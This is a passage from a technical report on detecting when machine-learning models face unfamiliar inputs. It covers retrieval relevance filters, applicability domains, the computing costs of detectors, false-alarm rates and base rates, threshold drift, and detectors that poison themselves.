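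risk(x) = f_U(x) / (f_U(x) + f_D(x)),

where f_U is the density of the background points and f_D is the density of the training data. In practice the trees cut the space into boxes. A box with 90 training records and 10 background points has a risk of 0.1, and a box with background points only has a risk of 1. The customer receives the boxes without the records.

Munson and Kegelmeyer worked at Sandia National Laboratories, where one group had a classifier that was accurate overall but struggled with rare anomalies. They checked 75 cases in which the classifier was confident and a second model reported a high risk, and 70 were outliers that needed a human analyst. The group then adopted separate models for classification and finding outliers. The check did not measure how many outliers went unflagged.

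An experiment with newspaper articles showed why a second model can help. The classifier had learned to distinguish regional news from paid death notices, and the unfamiliar articles were about real estate. A risk score computed from the classifier was worse at identifying the real estate articles than the second model was, because the classifier did not use a feature that was useless for its task but distinguished those articles.

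The second model failed on a different task. Munson and Kegelmeyer trained a malware detector on files from 2010, tested it on files from 2011, and looked for its mistakes. The trees could stop dividing the space too early, which left empty regions inside boxes marked as low-risk. In *Builtin vs. auxiliary detection of extrapolation risk*, Munson (2013) later compared two built-in measures of risk with two separate models, and found the separate models more reliable but recommended using both kinds. The edges of a box are limits on named variables, so a user can at least see why a single tree flagged an input. The tree cannot show the user similar cases, and it misses gaps smaller than its boxes.

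A firm that rents a model without access to its weights or internal features cannot use any of these substitutes unless the developer provides them. In this case, the argument that the firm cannot tell users when the model is extrapolating is nearly right. However, the firm can still compare an input with its own material, which is useful in one common type of product.

### Systems that answer from a document store

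Many companies rent a language model to answer questions from their own documents. The software finds the passages closest to the question and passes them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The company owns the documents, so it can check whether they cover a question even if it knows nothing about the model's training data.

Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested quick ways of doing this. Their software represents each document by 768 numbers and picks a small set of directions, often fewer than 15, along which the documents vary most or which best separate relevant questions from irrelevant ones. It then places the new question in this smaller space and finds the known questions within a fixed radius. It accepts the new question if most of these are relevant to the documents, and rejects it if most are irrelevant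 or if there are none within the radius.

With a store of expert answers about COVID-19 vaccines, this rule sorted 98.5 percent of questions correctly when the irrelevant ones came from other subjects. Accuracy was 76 percent on a sample of real messages that people from the internet forum 4chan had sent to attack a vaccine chatbot. Some of these hostile messages could be answered from the store.

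Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues mixed 150 relevant questions with 150 irrelevant 4chan messages and compared a small statistical classifier with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

| | Statistical classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant messages let through, of 150 | 102 | 61 |
| Relevant questions turned away, of 150 | 16 | 24 |
| Time per question | 26 microseconds | 3.2 seconds |

The classifier was about 120,000 times faster, but it let through two thirds of the messages it should have stopped. It had learned to recognize irrelevant messages from artificial attacks written by a language model, which may not have prepared it for real ones. Letting through so many messages did less harm than one might expect. Human raters gave the answers to those messages an average of 4.5 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.0 for the answers to the messages it caught. Across the whole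 test, irrelevant questions made the answers less relevant but no less correct.

The distance between a question and the documents in a store cannot be used to tell whether the language model itself is extrapolating. It is also an imperfect guide to whether the documents contain an answer. A question about a vaccine approved last week would be close to dozens of documents about other vaccines, none of which mention the new one.

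### Limits declared in advance

A developer can also state in advance which inputs a model is meant for. Chemists have done this the longest. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2004) asks for "a defined domain of applicability" in its principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. The domain covers the kinds of structure, physical properties and mechanisms for which the model gives reliable predictions. A developer might declare a model valid for certain classes of organic compound within a given range of molecular weights.

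Under the 2023 framework, the regulator should disregard a prediction for a substance outside the domain unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as a laboratory test being technically impossible. The framework encourages developers to build the domain check into their software, and the regulator should be able to verify the result independently. A customer can then learn that a substance is outside the domain without seeing any confidential studies.

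But the customer has to rely on the developer's choice of boundary. Narrowing the domain generally improves a model's measured performance but covers fewer substances. The domain may also contain regions with little data, so the framework has regulators examine the reliability of each prediction separately. It singles out models that look for structural fragments known to be harmful. If such a model finds none, the substance may be safe, or may contain a harmful fragment missing from the training data.

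Environmental scientists have a more exact method of showing where a model is extrapolating. To make a map, they measure soil or wildlife at scattered sites, train a model on climate and satellite data for those sites, and predict values everywhere else. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, cite a world map of soil nematodes (microscopic worms) that includes predictions for central Africa, where there were no training samples. They propose publishing every such map with its area of applicability, the area where the model's error should on average match the error measured in testing.

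To find this area, the software puts all variables on the same scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model. For each place k, it finds the distance d_k to the most similar training site and divides it by the average distance d̄ between training sites. The result is a dissimilarity index:

DI_k = d_k / d̄.

In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, a distance of 2.46 divided by an average of 2.29 gives an index of 1.07, so the place differs more from its closest match than training sites typically differ from each other. The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly sets aside part of the data and tests the model on it. Each training site gets its own index, based on its distance to the nearest site that was not set aside with it, and the threshold is the value that 95 percent of the sites do not exceed.

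Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the true values. On one map, with 50 training sites and values between 0 and 1, the model's typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The Alps and the west coast of Norway were the most unfamiliar regions. The index followed the true errors fairly closely (a correlation of 0.71), whereas disagreement among the model's 500 decision trees did not. The simulation favored the method because the variables in the model completely determined the mapped quantity. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between unfamiliarity and error where the variables are poor predictors.

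The index can fail to flag a place that resembles only one isolated training site. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts the training points within the threshold. The area also depends on how the developer tested the model. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) shows that testing on randomly chosen sites can produce a very high accuracy that holds only for a limited area. A map of familiar conditions doesn't prove that the model is accurate within them, so *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) recommends using the map alongside an independent test.

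Mapmakers need the training data only once, because a map covers a fixed set of places and they can compare every one with the data before publication. Readers then need only the map. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) did this for the Carpathian Mountains. A hospital cannot list its future patients, so it would need the training records, or a substitute for them, each time a new patient arrived.

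Engineers who build automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, a description of the system and of the conditions in which it should work safely. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, apply the idea to safety-critical systems in general, including aircraft autopilots. They illustrate its limits with a traffic-sign detector made for Europe. A check against the declared domain would catch a Chinese sign, which is outside it. The check would not catch a rare European sign, even though the model may never have learned to recognise it from the few training images that show it. The model may also fail on a European sign with more training images because of how its developers trained it, and the check would miss that too. Even checking the domain takes some work, because the vehicle has to detect that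 it has left it, for example when fog is thicker than its designers allowed for.

A range check is the simplest declared limit. Niv Mizrahi, a co-founder of the health technology company Emedgene, argues in VentureBeat that every deployed model should at least check whether each input value is within the range found in training. In healthcare, he would have the software return no result if a value is out of bounds. The developer needs to supply only two numbers per variable, or a list of permitted categories. Here is such a check on a hypothetical surgical patient:

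| Field | Training data | New patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 to 60 | 50 | Pass |
| Ethnicity | Four groups, including Hispanic | Hispanic | Pass |
| Body mass index | 18 to 41 | 27 | Pass |
| Systolic blood pressure | 95 to 180 | 130 | Pass |

Suppose, as in an example from Yousefzadeh and Cao, that all the Hispanic patients in the training set were between 30 and 40. If the set also included other patients aged 50 or older, a range check on age would raise no flag for a Hispanic patient of 50, and the doctor would not learn that the model had no data on such patients. When a range check does raise a flag, its explanation is as clear as any, because it names the variable and the limit.

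The developer could flag the 50-year-old patient by storing a separate age range for each ethnic group. But 20 variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three, and dividing the records more finely leaves fewer people to determine each limit. If the training set includes only one Hispanic woman with diabetes, the age range stored for that group is her age.

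## The computing cost of checking every input

Detecting an unfamiliar image or combination of values takes more computation than a simple range check. The software has to repeat that computation for every input, though most inputs are ordinary. Depending on the method, a check may run the model again, search stored training examples, fill up memory, or keep the user waiting.

### Running the model again

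A neural network makes a prediction by passing an input through its layers from first to last, which engineers call a forward pass. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a forward pass on one photograph takes about 8 billion additions and multiplications. A backward pass, which an ordinary prediction doesn't need, goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output. It takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

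The scores that take the least computation need no extra pass through the model. One is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the class probabilities the model has already computed. With 1,000 classes, finding it takes about 3,000 operations on top of the 8 billion.

ODIN, an older detector that researchers still use for comparison, costs far more. After the normal prediction, the software runs a backward pass to find out how to change each pixel so that the model becomes more confident. It then makes a tiny change of that kind:

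x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the predicted class and ε is the size of the change. Finally, it runs the altered image x̃ through the model. Familiar images tend to gain more confidence from the change than unfamiliar ones do, which makes the two kinds easier to tell apart. The backward pass costs as much as two forward passes and the altered image needs one more, so ODIN adds three forward passes to every prediction.

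Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, counted the extra operations and storage that various detectors need when ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet photographs. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, instead measured running time on a different network, processing one image at a time from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table combines the two sets of measurements.

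| Detector | Extra arithmetic, as a share of one forward pass | Extra storage | Running time, including the prediction (softmax = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Under 0.0001% | None | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64% | 10,495 MB | 4.63 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 113% | 25 MB | 3.15 |
| ODIN | 300% | Almost none | 3.05 |

The operation counts don't predict the running times well. ODIN does the most arithmetic, but the nearest-neighbour detector was the slowest, even though CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million. This is probably because fetching stored examples from memory takes longer than doing the arithmetic on them. Software that handles 200 images together can fetch each example once for all of them, while software that handles one image at a time has to fetch every example again for each image. The CIFAR-100 photographs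 are also tiny, so the model finishes quickly and any check is slow by comparison.

An ensemble consists of several models that developers train separately and then compare on each input. Gu and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of models. Using five copies of ResNet-50 instead of one would add 400 percent to the computation for each prediction, more than ODIN adds, and the developer would have to train all five. The copies would take up relatively little space, about 100 MB each, since ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights.

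Gu and colleagues propose a cheaper detector that works inside a single model. Their software finds the 5 percent of features that most affect the winning class score and sets them to zero. An unfamiliar image often owes its high score to a few features, so its score drops sharply, while a familiar image usually has support from many. Sending the altered features through the rest of the network would take another pass. The software avoids this by estimating the new scores from slopes that it has already calculated:

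new scores ≈ old scores + slopes × change in features.

The shortcut reduced the running time from 3.78 to 1.98 times that of the softmax check, and further reductions are probably possible. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the software altered features in the network's last internal layer, and most classifiers compute their class scores from those features with a linear formula. With a linear formula, the slopes are the model's weights, so the software needs no backward pass to find them and can calculate the new scores exactly with one small multiplication.

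A detector that needs more computation is not always better. Lee and colleagues also tested detection with a larger network trained on ImageNet. On clean photographs, the maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for ODIN and 0.76 for nearest neighbours. On photographs degraded with noise, blur or simulated weather, ODIN scored 0.80 and the softmax check 0.73, while nearest neighbours fell to 0.38, which is worse than guessing. A developer who expects clear pictures and chooses ODIN would therefore run three extra passes and get a worse detector.

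### Why estimates for the same detector differ

The Mahalanobis distance has some of the least consistent cost figures, partly because programmers implement it in different ways. In the version that Lee and colleagues counted, the software works through the 1,000 ImageNet classes one by one and does the expensive multiplication by the covariance matrix for each. Most of that work is unnecessary. For features e and a class average μ_c, the distance multiplies out to

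eᵀΣ⁻¹e − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹e + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The product Σ⁻¹e is the same for every class, so the software can calculate it once per image. The last term doesn't depend on the image, so the developer can calculate it in advance. Each image then requires one multiplication by a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, plus 2,048 multiplications per class, or about 6 million multiplications in total. This gives the same distance but adds roughly 0.15 percent to the computation in a forward pass, instead of 113 percent.

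The original Mahalanobis detector alters the input slightly, as ODIN does, before measuring the distance. This requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, which probably explains why Gu and colleagues found the detector about as slow as ODIN. A developer can leave out the alteration.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, timed detectors from PyTorch-OOD, a free software library, to find out whether a drone could check its own aerial photographs. They ran the tests on a Tesla T4, a graphics processor for data centres. Excluding the time for the model's prediction, a detector based on the largest class score took 0.15 milliseconds per image, one based on the maximum softmax probability took 0.25, and one based on the Mahalanobis distance took 3.7. The Mahalanobis detector was the most accurate of the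 three, but its AUROC was only 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the fastest.

Most users would not notice a delay of 3.7 milliseconds. It could matter on a fast drone that has to detect and avoid an obstacle within a few milliseconds, and the drone's own computer would probably be slower than a T4.

### Storing the training examples

A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an input is from the training examples most like it, so it has to keep the examples. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs, and ResNet-50 describes each with 2,048 features. At 4 bytes per number, the store takes up

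1,281,167 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 10.5 GB,

which is about a hundred times the size of the model. The Mahalanobis distance needs only an average for each of the 1,000 classes and one covariance matrix:

(1,000 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 2,048) × 4 bytes ≈ 25 MB.

A small embedded computer with 2 GB of memory could hold the averages and the matrix but not the photographs' features. A machine with enough memory for the features, reading them at 50 GB per second, would still take about a fifth of a second to compare one image with all of them.

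A developer can reduce the store by keeping fewer examples or fewer numbers for each. One detector in the comparison by Lee and colleagues keeps half of the ImageNet examples and still needs 5.3 GB. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) searched the ImageNet training set on an Apple laptop. They used separate, general-purpose image models to convert each photograph into a list of numbers. Their best results mostly came from a model that produces 768 numbers per image, which would reduce the store to about 3.9 GB. Their software treats a prediction as reliable if enough training images lie within a set distance of the new image.

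To search quickly, Kazanskii and Kasianov used a database that looks for close matches without comparing the new image with every stored one. Such a search can miss a neighbour. The share of accepted images should never fall as the permitted distance widens, but they saw small drops. The separate image model also adds a forward pass to every check.

Lee and colleagues propose a detector called DART that needs almost no storage or arithmetic. It sorts incoming images into those that seem familiar and those that don't, and keeps a running average of the features of each group. If a new image is at distance d_F from the familiar average and d_U from the unfamiliar one, its score is

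1 − d_F / (d_F + d_U).

DART scores an image by its distances from two averages, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar images. An image three times as far from the familiar average as from the unfamiliar one scores 0.25, and a low score counts as unfamiliar. DART stores both averages for five points in the network, which takes 9,680 numbers, or 0.04 MB. Scoring adds 0.02 percent to the arithmetic of a forward pass. DART was the most accurate detector in the ImageNet tests described above.

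DART needs a steady supply of unfamiliar images because it has to learn what they look like. In one test, its AUROC was 0.96 when half of the images in each batch of 200 were unfamiliar, but 0.70 when only a tenth were. Lee and colleagues reached 0.89 with only one unfamiliar image in a hundred by starting with five evenly mixed batches and then updating the averages more slowly. But those five batches contain 500 unfamiliar images, and a hospital that sees a few unusual patients a month would not have that many to start with. It would do better to use the Mahalanobis distance, which adds little computation.

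### Projecting an input onto the convex hull

The hull projection that Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend has one unknown weight for every training example. For the veterans' health records, the software has to find 838,860 weights for each new patient. Most turn out to be zero, but it isn't known in advance which ones.

One standard way to find the point of the hull closest to the new patient starts with any training example as its guess and improves it in steps. At each step, the software finds the training example that lies farthest in the patient's direction, then moves the guess part of the way towards that example. Since the guess is always a weighted average of training examples, it never leaves the hull. Each step goes through the whole training set once.

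With 23 variables per veteran, a step takes about 19 million multiplications, and 100 steps take about 1.9 billion. A processor that does 10 billion multiplications a second would finish in a fifth of a second. The records would fit in less than 80 MB.

On ImageNet features, a single step of hull projection takes 2.6 billion multiplications, as many as a complete nearest-neighbour search. A hundred steps would take about as much computation as 64 forward passes of ResNet-50, and a more exact answer would need more steps. Hull projection would then require by far the most computation of the methods compared here.

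A range check can settle some cases immediately, because a patient with any variable outside its training range is certainly outside the hull. The software still needs the projection to report how far outside the patient is and in which respects. The approximate hulls that Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest for protected data would also save time, because with a hull built from 1,000 points the software solves for only 1,000 weights.

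### Waiting for enough inputs

A drift monitor examines a whole batch of inputs, so the operator has to wait for the batch to fill before the computation can begin. Almansour and Tonguz tested monitors from two free libraries, Alibi Detect and NannyML, on batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. The monitors generally detected a change of dataset more often with larger batches. In the setting the paper describes most fully, the Cramér–von Mises test detected the change reliably even with 16 photographs, while others needed more.

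The reported times cover only the computation. They leave out the wait for a batch to fill, because it depends on how fast the pictures arrive. In many uses the wait would be so much longer that a few milliseconds more or less of computing would make no difference. A drone that takes a photograph every two seconds needs about half a minute to collect 16 and about two minutes to collect 64. At 15 metres per second, it would travel almost half a kilometre while collecting the smaller batch and almost 2 kilometres while collecting the larger one.

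The same statistical test ran faster in Alibi Detect than in NannyML. All the NannyML monitors ran on the main processor, while two of Alibi Detect's used the graphics processor and took less time. If a check runs on the main processor, a faster graphics processor will speed up the model but not the check, so the check will take up a larger share of the total time.

### Language models

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, with a forward pass for each, so writing usually takes much longer than reading the question. The computing time a check adds depends mainly on whether the model has to write more text.

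A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to have it answer the same question several times and check how much the answers agree. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. A company can generate them in parallel to shorten the wait, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. The method also measures only uncertainty, not how familiar the question is to the model.

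Other methods use numbers that the model computes anyway. Software can check the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, which adds almost no work but can only be done once the answer is complete. It can instead examine the model's features as soon as the model has processed the question. A linear classifier on those features needs only one multiplication per feature, but it has to be trained on suitable examples first.

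In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) timed a check on a model that summarizes news articles. The check uses features from the encoder, the part of the model that reads an article before another part writes the summary. They ran the model on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor, with 32 articles at a time and up to 512 word fragments per article.

| Step | Time for 32 articles |
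|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.52 milliseconds |
| AP-OOD check | 6.58 milliseconds |
| Reading the articles | 28.43 milliseconds |
| Writing the summaries | 34,940 milliseconds |

AP-OOD extends the Mahalanobis distance. The usual approach averages the features of all the words in a text and measures how far that average is from the training data, but averaging can hide what is unusual. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has one word near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD learns to give some words more weight than others, which preserves the difference.

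AP-OOD took about 13 times as long as the Mahalanobis distance but performed better. The model had trained on BBC articles, and the researchers tested whether each detector could recognise articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.97 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.69. A score based on the probabilities of the words in the finished summary, which the software could compute only after the 35 seconds of writing, had an AUROC of 0.42. In a translation task, the average AUROC was 0.72 for the word probabilities, 0.71 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.75 for AP-OOD.

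Hofmann and colleagues argue that the check can save as much computing time as it uses, because a system that rejects an unfamiliar article doesn't have to summarize it. In their timings, the check takes about 1/5,300 of the time needed to write a summary, so rejecting about one article in 5,300 would make up for the time spent checking, provided that each rejection saved an equal share of the work. That may not hold when a processor handles 32 articles together, because removing one doesn't save time unless another takes its place.

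The saving also depends on how long the summaries are. Hofmann and colleagues fixed the length to keep their measurements consistent. The timings in their table put the encoder's share of the total running time below 0.1 percent, but elsewhere in the paper they put it at about 10 percent. If 10 percent is right, writing a summary takes only about 256 milliseconds, and the check has to reject one article in 39 to save as much time as it takes.

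An extrapolation report as Yousefzadeh and Cao describe it would not save computing time in this way, because the user still gets the answer along with the warning. When a system does reject articles, some of the time it saves comes from turning away ordinary ones by mistake. But the check takes so little time that it hardly needs to save any. It adds 0.02 percent to the model's running time on the timings in the table, and only about 2 percent on the less favourable figure. If the processor drew 400 watts throughout, the check would use about 2.6 joules for 32 articles, and writing the summaries would use about 14,000.

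The model in these timings has a separate encoder, which most chatbots lack. But chatbots also process the user's message before they start to write, and a detector can use the features from that stage. When Hofmann and colleagues tried this with Pythia-160M, a small model built like most chatbots, AP-OOD detected unfamiliar texts such as clinical notes and company reports with an average AUROC of 0.87.

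### When the burden is negligible

Yousefzadeh and Cao claim that the added computation is negligible, and the arithmetic supports this for the decisions they mostly discuss. A hospital that assesses 200 patients a day with a model like the one for the veterans would spend about 40 seconds a day on hull projections, which take a fifth of a second each. A lender with a similar amount of data could check each applicant while a loan officer opens the file.

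The same projection would be a serious expense for a company that screens card payments for fraud. At 5,000 payments a second, it would keep 1,000 processors busy, and each customer would wait an extra fifth of a second at the till. The company would have to use a score that needs less computation, such as leverage, which takes only a few hundred multiplications for 23 variables.

For images, checking every input adds little computation if the software can compute the score from the model's existing output or features. This includes the Mahalanobis distance if it is implemented efficiently, but not ODIN, ensembles or the hull projection. A nearest-neighbour search may be practical on a large server but impossible on a small device. For language models, checking the features takes little computation compared with generating a long answer, but generating repeated answers multiplies the largest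 part of the computation.

The computation required is a weak reason to leave out extrapolation reports altogether, but a better reason to leave out the more informative ones. Most of the scores that need little computation can't show a doctor that a patient is ten years too old for the training data. A hull projection can, and it is practical to compute for tables of modest size, which are also the data for which its explanations make sense.

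### Keeping the detector up to date

When a developer retrains a model, its features change, so a detector that uses them can no longer rely on the averages, covariance matrix or stored examples from the old version. The developer has to run the whole training set through the new model to compute them again. For ImageNet, this would take about 21 minutes at 1,000 photographs a second.

Staff time is likely to cost more than the computing. After the model is retrained, someone has to choose a new threshold, test the detector on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and release it together with the model, because a detector paired with the wrong version of the model may produce meaningless scores without any visible error. Even the maximum softmax probability, which needs no stored data, needs a new threshold if the retrained model is more or less confident than the old one. A hospital that bought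 the model without the training records depends on the developer to supply a new summary of them with each update.

Detectors that don't use the model's own features avoid much of this work. A convex hull in the original variables stays the same when the developer retrains the model on the same records. If the developer adds records, the hull can only grow, so anyone who was inside it stays inside. The separate image model that Kazanskii and Kasianov use also stays the same when the classifier changes, and the developer only has to add the features of any new training photographs to the store. However, this method needs an extra forward pass for every image, and it may classify an image as familiar even though the classifier represents it in an unusual way.

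## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Even a detector that needs almost no computation creates work, because people have to read its flags and some of the flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags depends on how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, where the developer sets the threshold, and how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, which the developer doesn't control.

### What the error rates measure

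A false alarm is a flag on an ordinary input, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the software flags. A missed detection is an unfamiliar input that gets no flag, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the software flags. A doctor who sees a flag needs a different figure, the flag precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. A flag counts as correct if the input is unfamiliar, even if the model answers it correctly.

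A flag can be accurate and still count as a false alarm, because a false alarm usually means a flag on an in-distribution input. By this standard, the convex hull test would raise false alarms on more than half of Yousefzadeh and Cao's census records, even though every flagged record would lie outside the convex hull of the training data.

Research papers often report FPR@95, the "false positive rate at 95 percent". Li and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as ordinary when the threshold lets 95 percent of ordinary inputs through, so the "false positives" are missed detections. Users would get false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary inputs, however good or bad the detector, because the threshold is set to flag that share.

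Li and colleagues tested scores based on the model's output, such as the maximum softmax probability, on 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The average FPR@95 was over 60 percent, meaning the scores caught fewer than 40 percent of the unfamiliar images. They did worse with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, missing more than 92 percent of the unfamiliar sentence pairs from two other datasets.

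The figure varies widely with the model and the test images. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites a range of 60 to 96 percent from a standard benchmark. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports lower averages for one vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, with 43 percent for the softmax probability and 27 percent for the Mahalanobis distance. With that model, the softmax figure ranged from 14 percent on a collection of wildlife photographs to 58 percent on a collection of scenes.

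Some researchers use the name FPR@95 for the opposite quantity. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers differ in whether they treat familiar or unfamiliar inputs as the "positive" class. When unfamiliar inputs are the positive class, FPR@95 is a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. For one of their simulated detectors, the figure was 46 percent under that convention and 80 percent under the one Li and colleagues use.

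### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 1 percent of them unfamiliar. Its detector flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs and catches 40 percent of unfamiliar ones, slightly better than the average Li and colleagues found.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary inputs | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
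| All inputs | 53,500 | 946,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 53,500 flags are correct, a precision of about 7.5 percent, or one flag in 13. In general,

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could raise only 4,000 false alarms among 990,000 ordinary inputs. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 percent, a twelfth of the original.

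Raising the threshold won't achieve this, because it also reduces the detection rate. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.84. At a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, it catches only about 10 percent of the unfamiliar inputs, and precision reaches 21 percent. A precision of 50 percent requires a threshold so high that the detector catches about 100 of the 10,000 unfamiliar inputs.

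Computer security researchers have known about this problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to software that detects intruders on a network. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine learning detectors in the field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand.

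A test can hide the problem if it contains too many unusual cases. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a monitor for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). The monitor measures how far a run departs from successful ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 98 percent in a test where 87 percent of the runs had failed. They calculate that with the same detection rate of 63 percent and false-alarm rate of 10 percent, precision would fall to 25 percent if one run in 20 failed, and to 6 percent if one in 100 did. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and detection rates for rare events, but warns that precision is misleading when those events are more common in the test data than in real use.

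A detector's flags are more often correct when unfamiliar inputs are common. Suppose the surgical hospital's model has no training data on patients over 60, who make up 30 percent of the hospital's patients. With the same detection rate of 40 percent and false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the software would raise 120 correct flags and 35 false ones per 1,000 patients, a precision of 77 percent.

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. In the example of a million inputs, staff have to review about 13 flags to find one unfamiliar input. That could be worthwhile if each review takes a minute and a missed case could lead to a death, but not if each review takes a specialist an hour and most unfamiliar inputs are harmless.

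### Thresholds that go out of date

Before launch, a developer usually has plenty of ordinary inputs but few examples of the unfamiliar ones to come, so the obvious method is to set the threshold on training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this method in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to flag 10 percent of ordinary inputs flagged 19.4 percent when set on training data, and 10 percent when set on held-out ordinary inputs from the test data.

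The new inputs had more widely spread features than the training inputs, so more of them crossed the threshold. This may be partly because training fits the model to its training examples, which makes their features less spread out than those of new examples of the same kind. Moving the centre of the reference data did not help. Even correcting with the true average and spread of the new features removed only about three quarters of the extra crossings.

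After launch, the ordinary inputs can change too, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. How much harm this does depends on the gap between the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated pairs of detectors with identical AUROCs. In one detector the two groups of scores were far apart, so many thresholds worked well. In another they were close together, and a slightly lower threshold would have flagged many ordinary inputs. The AUROC does not measure this gap because it depends only on the order of the scores.

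The operator could reset the threshold using recent inputs, but some of those may be unfamiliar, and nobody has labelled which ones. Balachandran proposes a correction. Suppose a hospital wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent and assumes that no more than 20 percent of its recent patients are unfamiliar. The software then flags the highest-scoring 8 percent of all recent patients. At least 80 of every 100 patients are ordinary under this assumption, so even if all 8 flagged patients were ordinary, the false-alarm rate would be at most 10 percent. The full method adds an allowance for sampling error and can estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs from the data, given a further assumption.

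Where the old threshold had drifted noticeably, this method reduced the average false-alarm rate to 4.2 percent. It typically caught about two thirds as many unfamiliar inputs as a perfectly placed threshold would have.

Part of this loss is unavoidable without labels. A hospital's scores may rise one month because it is seeing more of its own unusual patients, or because it is seeing patients from a new population who resemble them, and the scores can be the same in both cases. A method that limits false alarms in the first case must therefore leave some patients from the new population unflagged in the second. Balachandran proves that when false alarms are limited to 10 percent and 5 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, no method that relies on unlabelled data can guarantee catching more than 69 percent of the unfamiliar inputs.

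### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors adjust to new conditions by learning from the inputs they receive, as DART does. Balachandran studied a type that stores inputs with high scores as examples of the unfamiliar, and gives a new input a higher score if it resembles them. Such a detector can poison itself:

1. Unfamiliar inputs often arrive in bursts, so many batches contain none.
2. The software adds a fixed share of every batch to its collection. From a batch with no unfamiliar inputs, it adds the most unusual of the ordinary ones.
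3. Other ordinary inputs that resemble these now get higher scores.
4. Those inputs are then more likely to enter the collection from the next batch, which raises the scores of still more ordinary inputs.

If ρ is the share of the collection that is really ordinary, the share of new entries that are really ordinary was close to a + bρ in the experiments, with a about 0.05 and b about 0.945. The collection stops changing when the two shares are equal:

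ρ = a + bρ, so ρ = a / (1 − b) ≈ 0.91.

An error rate of 5 percent in a clean collection therefore grows about eighteenfold. When 1 percent of inputs were unfamiliar and arrived in bursts, ordinary inputs made up more than 90 percent of the typical collection within a few batches, and detection became worse in all 96 settings. The contamination was worst when unfamiliar inputs were rarest, because almost every batch then contained only ordinary inputs. These detectors came to flag almost nothing, so their false-alarm rate fell towards zero, and an operator who watched only for too many alarms would have noticed nothing wrong.

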